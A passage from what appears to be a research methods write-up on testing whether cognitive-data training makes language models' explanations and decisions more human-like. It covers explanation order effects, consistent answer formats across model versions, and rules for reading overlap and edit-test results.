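For Qwen and Gemma, writing the explanation first clearly made a difference. The evidence is weaker for Phi, whose answers often differed even when the explanation came after the choice it explained and so could not have influenced it. Some of these differences are probably due to randomness in how the models generated answers, and running the choice-only format twice would show how many. Phi's average answer also hardly changed, because 15.3% of its answers became less supportive and 14.4% became more supportive.

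In a before-and-after comparison that uses self-explanations, every version of the model should answer in the same format. Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. If the researcher compares such a model with an earlier version that answered directly, the change of format could alter the answers regardless of the training data. Collecting answers in one format and explanations in another would also be a mistake, because the explanation may then be for a different answer. Cai and colleagues treat the explanations as text the models produced on request, not as a measure of internal reasoning.

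### Reading the results together

The researcher should decide before the study what counts as a rise in overlap. A reasonable rule would require the interval for the gain over each control to lie above zero, and the gain to appear also on the reviews both models classified correctly. A wide interval that includes zero is inconclusive, so it doesn't show that overlap stayed flat. Cai and colleagues set a margin in advance and accepted a model as equivalent to people only if the whole interval for the difference lay within it. For overlap, the margin might be 0.03 in either direction. The same rules apply to the edit test, where "more human-like" means closer to people's responses than the controls are.

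| | Response to edits more human-like | Response to edits no more human-like |
|---|---|---|
| **Overlap up** | The cognitive data probably led the model to use evidence more as people do on this task, though it may still combine the words differently. | The model's explanations look more human, but there is no sign that its decisions became more human-like. |
| **Overlap flat** | The model's decisions became more human-like in a way that the marked words or the attributions don't capture. | There is no evidence that the cognitive data changed the model's reasoning beyond what ordinary training did. |
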